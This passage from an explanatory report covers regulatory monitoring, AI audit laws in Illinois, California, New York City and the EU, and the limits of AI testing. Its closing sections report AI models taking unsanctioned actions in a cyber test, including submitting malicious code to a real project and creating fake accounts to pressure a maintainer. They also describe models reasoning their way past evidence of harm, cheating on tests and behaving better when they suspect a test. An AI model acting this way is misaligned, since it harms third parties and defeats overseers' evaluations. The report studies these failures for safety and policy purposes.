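Paperwork may also take time from real precautions. Risk & Regulation's *artefacts of risk management* describes this as the danger of accountability "crowding out" performance, and raises as a research question when risk registers start to distract the people who fill them in. A manager updating the register has less time to inspect the warehouse, but listing hazards could also lead the manager to fix one.

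An inspector can test for decoupling by picking a precaution from the plan and checking whether staff take it. Finding out whether decoupling affects injuries requires comparing workplaces, and Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) complain in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that their field has little high-quality research on interventions. In a talk that the Australian regulator Comcare published as *should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, Provan and Rae asked a group of inspectors what evidence they rely on when they try to influence frontline work by regulating management systems.

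### Rules aimed at a small part of the harm

Sometimes everyone complies honestly, the hazard shrinks, and the total harm hardly changes because the hazard was a minor cause. The arithmetic is simple:

fall in total harm = share of harm from the targeted cause × fraction of it the rule prevents

Suppose bad brakes cause 5% of a warehouse's injuries and the brake log prevents half of those. Total injuries then fall by 2.5%, or one injury a year in a warehouse that has 40. Likewise, even if New Jersey's car inspections had prevented every crash involving a vehicle malfunction, total crashes would have fallen by only about 2%.

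Researchers can check whether a rule addresses only a small share of harm by counting harm separately for each cause. If injuries from brake failure halve while total injuries barely change, the brake rule works but covers a small part of the problem. If injuries from brake failure don't fall either, researchers should look for neglected work, false records or unused plans. In New Jersey, even deaths from car failure did not detectably rise after inspections ended, so the small share of deaths caused by car failure can't be the whole explanation there.

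Lawmakers can do most of this arithmetic before they pass a rule, but they need to be careful because the shares for different causes can add up to more than 100%. When a speeding driver with bad brakes hits someone, for example, fixing either problem might have prevented the crash, so the crash counts towards both shares. Tackling a minor cause may well be worthwhile if the precaution is cheap, but it is unlikely to reduce total harm by much, and the lack of a large fall does not show that nobody complied.

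### When restaurants watched their waiters

The clearest evidence that monitoring can work comes from American restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a draft of a study published two years later, looked at 392 restaurants in five chains that installed software to detect theft by waiters. A waiter might, for example, pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale in the computer. The software sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases.

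The restaurants got the software at different times, depending on the supplier's installation schedule. The timing seems to have been unrelated to how much theft a restaurant had, which made a difference-in-differences comparison possible. Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,975 a week.

Some of that revenue may come from preventing theft that the software had never identified. Drink sales, where waiters steal most often, rose by 10.5%. But hidden theft would have to have fallen by more than 120 times as much as identified theft to explain the whole increase in revenue. Tips on credit card bills also rose by 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 14.8%, which suggests better service. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from managers replacing thieves with honest waiters.

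In the draft, the researchers explained this with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Waiters who could no longer steal made up the lost income by selling more and earning better tips. Truck drivers who lost driving hours may have made up their income by hurrying. In both cases people moved their effort to whatever still paid, which the restaurants had arranged to be good service.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), the published version, examined four possible mechanisms. Joe's summary for a university course, *Week 11*, says the results cast doubt on the idea that waiters were replacing lost income. The researchers thought it more likely that waiters felt managers were now watching their work in general. If the gain came from waiters seeking more tips, repeating it elsewhere would depend on how people are paid. If it came from a feeling of being watched, it might spread to unmeasured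 work in many settings, but it could also fade once staff learn how little the software monitors. The reduction in theft, however, was still growing in the third month.

Other studies of monitoring have had mixed results. The 2013 draft cites research on corruption in which closer monitoring of one kind of misconduct may have pushed people towards another. It also cites a study of teachers whose employers began to monitor attendance and a study of extra policing in particular neighbourhoods, neither of which found such a shift.

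A restaurant is also an easier case than a regulated industry. The owner wants less theft and better service, and can see the revenue from both. A regulator has to watch a firm that may not want the safety measure, and often can't observe the result.

### When monitoring should help

Monitoring should reduce harm when the measured activity causes much of that harm and doing the activity well doesn't crowd out something more important. It also helps if the easiest way to get a good reading is to remove the hazard.

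Frequent or unpredictable measurement makes that more likely. Around American sites that took readings one day in three, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3% and could easily have been zero. Zou found some gaming at one-in-three sites far from any daily monitor, so doubling the frequency from one day in six may not eliminate it. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, and switching all of the roughly 600 one-in-six sites to daily monitoring would cost about $12 million a year. A secret random schedule might prevent much of the gaming for less money, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because it is easier to administer.

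Officials also have to act on the readings. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of China's introduction of air pollution monitors, found that once the monitors were in place, officials took more and better-targeted enforcement action against local firms, and total pollution fell. These monitors measured the air, which is close to the harm, so a firm could not have improved the reading by moving production to an unmonitored boiler nearby.

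Monitoring operators need to stay independent of those they measure. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, studied Chinese cities that signed contracts with the firms that operated their air monitoring stations. Measured air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing. The air may have become cleaner, or the firms may have skewed the readings in the cities' favor. Comparing the stations' readings with data from a source that neither the city nor the firm controls would show which happened.

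## What do AI audit laws ask auditors to check?

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. From January 2028, auditors will report each year on whether a developer has published a safety plan and followed it. They don't have to test any model or decide whether the plan is good enough, so a developer with a weak plan could pass.

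California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Most duties in the state laws concern documents and procedures. The main exceptions are Illinois's rules on incident reports and misleading statements, which relate more to what a model does.

### The companies and risks that Illinois covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

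The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning.

The Act is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

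- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A model that gave a thousand people dangerous medical advice in separate conversations would fall outside this definition. So even a perfect audit would leave out much of the everyday harm that AI might cause.

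From January 1, 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does).

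This is management-based regulation, like the rules for food safety plans. The developer sets its own thresholds and picks its own safeguards. It must review the framework every year and can change it at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

### How the annual audit works

Each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework rules. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

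Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but whether it pays and how much can't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but not the problem in Gujarat, where auditors needed plants to hire them again.

If an auditor charges four developers $2 million a year each (the figures are invented) and a critical report loses it one client for five years, it loses $10 million in fees, even though no payment depended on an audit's result. The Act doesn't assign auditors at random, limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer, or provide for back-checks. Few companies are likely to meet both the computing and the revenue thresholds, so each client will probably matter a lot to an auditor.

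The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits help protect trade secrets, but they would make it harder for anyone to check later how the auditor reached its conclusions.

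The Act has no specific provision on access to the model itself. An auditor might argue that it needs to run the model to check a claim, and the developer could reply that a compliance audit needs only records.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improving compliance;
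- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its duties;
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to describe and justify what it removed.

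It isn't clear whether state officials will see more than the public does. They can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. If officials see only the public version, they will struggle to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing failure.

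Under the Act, a developer can be liable for skipping the audit, breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or making a misleading statement. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company that meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

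The published report may deter developers more than the fine does. Publicity seems to have improved safety at American workplaces and helped clean up poultry plants, and a developer's customers and employees might also react to a list of promises it broke. Whether they do depends on how much of the list is redacted.

### How a weak plan could pass

Consider two invented companies that test their models with the same 20 questions about making a dangerous virus. Both models answer 15 correctly.

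| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at which its framework treats a model as dangerous | 20 | 10 |
| Model's score | 15 | 15 |
| Safeguards its framework then requires | None | A filter and an outside review |
| What the company did | Released the model with no safeguards | Released the model with the filter, before the review was finished |
| Likely audit finding | Complied | Material deviation |

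Company A's product is more dangerous, but its audit is better. Company B violated its own framework, so it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. It could most easily avoid the same finding next year by removing the outside review from its framework and publishing a justification.

An auditor could still object to Company A's framework, which has to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If most experts thought a score of 10 was dangerous, the auditor might say Company A had not properly dealt with the standard. But Company A could reply that it had considered the standard and explained its own choice. The Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so no court has decided how much this wording requires.

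The auditor who gave Jensen Farms a high score had the same problem, because no regulation required the disinfectant that was missing. A more honest or independent auditor would not solve this problem for Company A either.

Still, California's workplace inspections suggest that checking whether a company follows its plan is probably better than checking only whether it has one. The Illinois audit covers both the document and its implementation, so it could make a good framework more effective, though it can do much less about a bad one.

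### Rules that get closer to the real risk

The required assessment of internal controls could help with problems that don't appear in any framework. For example, an auditor might find that the person responsible for stopping a dangerous release reports to the person responsible for meeting the release date, an arrangement that can make even a well-written framework fail. But controls are only procedures, and a company with excellent controls could use them to enforce Company A's threshold.

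The ban on misleading statements may turn out to be more useful. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

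The auditor has to check the section that contains this ban, which also requires developers to summarise the results of risk assessments when they release a model. Suppose a developer writes that its model showed little ability to attack computer networks, but its records show that the model broke into half of the networks in the test. An auditor with unredacted access could compare the two and establish whether the developer had reported the result honestly, but not whether the test was hard enough or whether the developer ran it properly.

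The ban also limits what Company A can say. The company can follow its weak framework, but announcing that a score of 15 shows the model is safe may be a misleading statement, so it would face less legal risk if it said very little.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

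- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require harm to have happened already. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has been hurt, the theft is not a reportable incident under this definition. Deception is the only one of the four that can warn of harm before it happens, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. That exception is sensible, since companies might otherwise avoid running such tests. The test results may still appear in the developer's summary of its risk assessments.

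Incident counts will be as hard to interpret as food recall counts, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more deception to report. From 2029, the state will publish anonymised, combined figures in an annual report, so readers won't be able to tell which developer had the incidents.

Incident reporting is also in a different section of the Act from the one the auditor has to check. The auditor can examine whether the developer followed its framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to check the incident reports.

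Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, so these summaries could give officials an earlier warning than a report published at release. The auditor can confirm that the developer sent them.

### Audits that California considered and dropped

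Illinois based much of its law on California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, which also requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a July 2025 version of the bill would also have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

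*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the Substack writer nomadsvagabonds, recounts how the Assembly Appropriations Committee later removed the audit requirement. The committee also raised the threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weaker after the technology industry lobbied. The abandoned audit would have shared the Illinois audit's limitation, because it would have checked developers against their own protocols.

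New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, also does not require audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) says the Illinois requirement has no equivalent in either state. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), considers the three laws very similar apart from the audits. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, all three focus on frontier models and the most severe harms, and leave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

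Because the laws are so similar, a developer can probably use much the same framework in all three states. People in California and New York could then learn from an Illinois audit whether the developer follows that framework, even though those states don't require an audit.

### California's rules for auditors

A year later, on September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, which regulate auditors but don't require anyone to use them.

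SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must decide how auditors can qualify and when they should lose that status. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations can accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit to operate in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible".

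Developers have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This could encourage companies to get a serious assessment, but it could also lead them to look for a lenient auditor, so it matters how strictly the agency decides which auditors qualify.

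Selection will also make voluntary assessments hard to learn from, because the companies that volunteer may be the ones that expect to do well.

SB 813 may allow for deeper checks than the Illinois audit. An applicant must name the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation. An organisation could therefore specialise in testing models. But the enacted definition of a covered audit includes only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in another California State Assembly analysis, also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

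AB 1405 uses the same definition. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without joining a public register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't evaluate their own work, and individuals can't negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. Someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months can't work on the audit either.

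An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law dropped that restriction, so auditors can take such a job as soon as the audit ends. Accountants and accounting firms can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules.

AB 1405 improves on Illinois's law by requiring the auditor to list what it did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. A reader can then tell whether the auditor found no problem or never saw the relevant files. But AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, whereas Illinois developers must publish theirs.

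Buyers can learn little about an auditor's quality from the register. The agency publishes the information that auditors supply, along with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. But anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Illinois has no equivalent way to remove a bad auditor from the market.

More rules may follow, since Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

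### Could another government's rules replace the state audits?

The Illinois Act allows a developer to comply by following a federal rule if state officials decide that the rule is good enough. The federal rule must have incident reporting requirements at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. It must also require independent audits of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. The Act seems to require more checking of incident reporting in these federal audits than in its own.

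Developers can't use European rules in the same way, because the provision covers only federal laws, regulations and guidance. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) had asked California to avoid requirements that duplicated or conflicted with those of similar democracies. The company said it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which it argued already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

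OpenAI also pointed to its commitment to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on evaluating capabilities related to national security. Such evaluations examine what a model can do, which the Illinois audit is not required to examine. But OpenAI's commitment was voluntary, and a test result does not by itself require a developer to add safeguards.

The federal government may prefer that states have no AI audit laws. Illinois enacted its AI safety law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

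### Documents, processes, test results and outcomes

An auditor who checks a document confirms that it exists and covers the right subjects. Checking a process means finding out whether staff did what the document describes. A test result is evidence of what a model can do or how it behaves, and an outcome is the harm itself. The main duties in the state laws compare like this:

| Duty | Who checks it | What the check verifies |
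|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on ten subjects (Illinois) | Auditor | Document |
| Follow the framework (Illinois) | Auditor | Process |
| Maintain internal controls (Illinois) | Auditor | Process |
| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model (Illinois) | Auditor | Document, or an honestly reported test result if the auditor sees the original data |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Illinois) | Auditor and attorney general | Sometimes a test result |
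| Report critical safety incidents (Illinois) | State officials | Mostly outcomes, plus deception by a model |
| Follow internal safety standards (California, AB 1405) | Auditor, if the company hires one | Process |
| Register as an auditor (California, AB 1405) | State agency | Document |
| Assess a model's risks (California, SB 813) | Designated organisation, if the company hires one | Possibly a test result |

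None of these duties requires an auditor to run a test. Gujarat's back-checks worked by repeating the auditor's measurements. A second auditor in Illinois could reread the developer's records but would learn little about the model if those records were wrong.

Having auditors check processes is defensible, because catastrophes are rare and tests of models are still developing. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators have to rely on management rules under these conditions. But the state could still require an auditor to repeat some of the developer's own tests, whatever those tests are.

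### Why OpenAI supports the California laws and software companies don't

Supporters of the Illinois law mostly argue that governments should act before a disaster. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, the law's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said she wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

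OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, explained the company's support for the California bills in a post titled *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and said that until Congress acts, OpenAI would support state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem". OpenAI saw SB 813 as infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 as a source of standards for auditors.

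OpenAI gave up little by supporting these laws, since neither requires it to undergo an audit and SB 813 could help it defend a lawsuit. It would take on more obligations if Congress adopted the mandatory national rules it called for. Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also backed the California legislation. The article doesn't give the company's reasons.

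The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for business software companies, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating an auditing regime before the infrastructure to support it existed. National and international bodies were still writing AI standards, and the group thought California should build on their work instead of adding its own rules. A year earlier, its *BSA Letter to California's Senate Appropriations Committee Regarding AB 1405* (2025) had called the AI auditing industry "immature".

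The group is probably right. California legislators gave the same reason for delaying their audit requirement, since abandoned, until 2030, and Illinois has allowed a delay of only about a year and a half. Auditors have to follow generally accepted standards, which may not exist yet for many questions about frontier models. But the immaturity of standards is a better argument against requiring audits immediately than against registering auditors. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to buy an audit, and SB 813 requires the agency to consider existing national and international standards.

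The group's complaint about fragmentation has some merit, because a company that sells ordinary business software could face different rules in every state. The complaint is weaker for frontier developers. Although Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging "patchwork", Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Illinois's audit requirement is one of the few large differences.

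The first reports under the Illinois law will appear in 2028 at the earliest, so nobody can use them yet to settle the argument about auditors' competence. But auditors have already worked under older laws covering hiring software in New York City and online platforms in the European Union.

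## What do existing AI audits and tests show?

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. There is no good evidence yet that either requirement reduced discrimination or any other harm. In New York, few employers seem to have published an audit.

Tests of frontier AI models measure behaviour more directly. Some models cheat on tasks far more often than others. Models that almost always answer easy questions correctly on one try do noticeably worse when they have to be right on every try. But test results don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, partly because newer models often recognise that they are being tested.

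### The ratio that New York employers must publish

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions and largely replaces human judgement. Employers that use such software must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The employer or the software's supplier chooses and pays the auditor. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

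Most of the audit is arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then compares each group with the one selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Here is an invented example:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 180 | 22.5% | 0.75 |

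If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so this employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. But under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, and a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a lawsuit under other laws. The risk of a lawsuit gives the employer reason to fix the tool, but also to avoid publishing the ratio.

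The impact ratio can also mislead when an audit combines different jobs. Suppose a tool selects 40% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 10% of applicants for office jobs, regardless of sex. If 800 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the rest apply for office jobs, the tool selects 340 men and 160 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.47, although the tool selects men and women at the same rate in each job. If most women had applied for warehouse jobs and most men for office jobs, a tool biased against women in both jobs could still select more women than men.

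### An empty web page can mean two things

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, each under 5% of the total.

That doesn't mean 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a covered tool doesn't have to post an audit, and employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tool is covered. A company can decide, for example, that its recruiters make the real decisions and the software only advises them. When an employer's website has no audit, outsiders can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

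Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results may also have decided that the law didn't cover them and not published them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 40 get a ratio below 0.8, and 35 of those 40 don't publish. The public then sees 65 audits, and 60 of them (92%) have ratios of at least 0.8.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

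This was a kind of back-check, although it tested the regulator and not the auditors. The 17 are only possible violations, since some of the companies may be exempt. One company can also account for more than one of them. Even so, the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing. Complaints are unlikely to reveal these violations, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

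### Did the hiring law reduce discrimination?

Both reviews measured compliance. The audits measure something closer to harm, because an impact ratio describes what happened to real applicants. But the ratio doesn't account for their qualifications, and it leaves out anyone who saw the notice and didn't apply.

No study seems to have examined whether discrimination fell after the law took effect. The published audits would be hard to use for such a study, because they begin only when the law did and come from the few employers that chose to publish.

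Researchers could instead send matched fictitious applications to the same national employers in New York and in other cities, and compare how the gaps in callbacks change. They would need data from before the law, which earlier experiments might provide. For now, the evidence supports the third verdict, that nobody has measured well enough to know.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit at least once a year. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The big accounting firms wrote most of the first reports, which were published in late 2024.

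The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. No firm can audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to keep a client for ten years still has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

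Platforms must also assess whether their services contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children or interference in elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The auditor has to judge whether the platform met these duties. The European Commission's detailed rules provide for tests of the platform's algorithms, so an auditor could check, for example, whether a recommendation system still shows harmful videos to a teenager's account after the platform says it has fixed the problem.

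The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. A bad audit can lead to a fine only if the Commission acts.

The Commission's first fine under the Act reveals little about the auditors. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over the misleading design of its blue check marks, its poor archive of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, months before the first audits were due, so the audits did not prompt it. The fine also does not show that X's auditor missed the violations, because a platform can fail to fix a fault that its auditor reported. To learn what auditors miss, researchers would have to compare an audit with the Commission's findings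 on the same duty, at the same platform and in the same period.

These audits mostly measure compliance, with some testing of how the platform behaves. An audit opinion doesn't show whether fewer teenagers were harmed. Comparing European users with users elsewhere might show this, but platforms often make the same change worldwide, which would hide any benefit.

### What would make an AI test predictive?

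A test of a frontier model can measure behaviour that no document would reveal. But to predict how the model will behave in use, the test has to resemble use in the ways that matter. A model tested with its safeguards switched off may be much more dangerous than the version customers get, and one tested on short questions may behave differently on a task that takes hours.

The number of runs also limits what a test can show. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 1%. (With no events in n runs, the upper 95% confidence bound is roughly 3 ÷ n.) At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would misbehave in about 10,000 of them.

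The model also has to behave the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Volkswagen's cars didn't, and their software only had to recognise a standard laboratory routine. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, can have a similar effect even if nobody designed the system to cheat. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test. Then

measured rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when not suspicious

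Suppose two models both misbehave 20% of the time when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do:

| | Runs in which it suspects a test | Measured misbehaviour | Misbehaviour when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Newer model | 90% | 2% | 20% |

The newer model looks almost ten times safer, but the two are equally dangerous in ordinary use if neither suspects a test. Looking only at runs in which the model didn't mention a test would help if those runs were otherwise typical. They may not be, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

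### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested how well several models could break into computer systems by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

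In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools, so the model's actions couldn't reach the internet. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, which models commonly rely on in long tasks, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

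After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules, but it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would cause harm. Mythos 5 was the worst case. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

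The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. The models considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

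Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training rewarded models for finishing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they lacked details of the training. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

For an auditor, asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work. In earlier cyber tests by UK AISI, all five models broke the rules, but when researchers questioned them later, fewer than half of their answers described the behaviour as wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some.

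The July incident also offers a rare chance to compare test results with behaviour outside a simulation. Anthropic investigated similar incidents in which its models misread evidence that they were on the real internet and took reckless actions to finish a task. The company had described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes about its models, but it considers the incidents more serious. Its earlier tests therefore seem to have identified these kinds of misbehaviour but underestimated how severe they could be. This is only weak evidence about ordinary use, since the AISI incident and at least one of Anthropic's happened during cyber tests.

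### Do newer models behave better or recognise the test?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cyber challenges, to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
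| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

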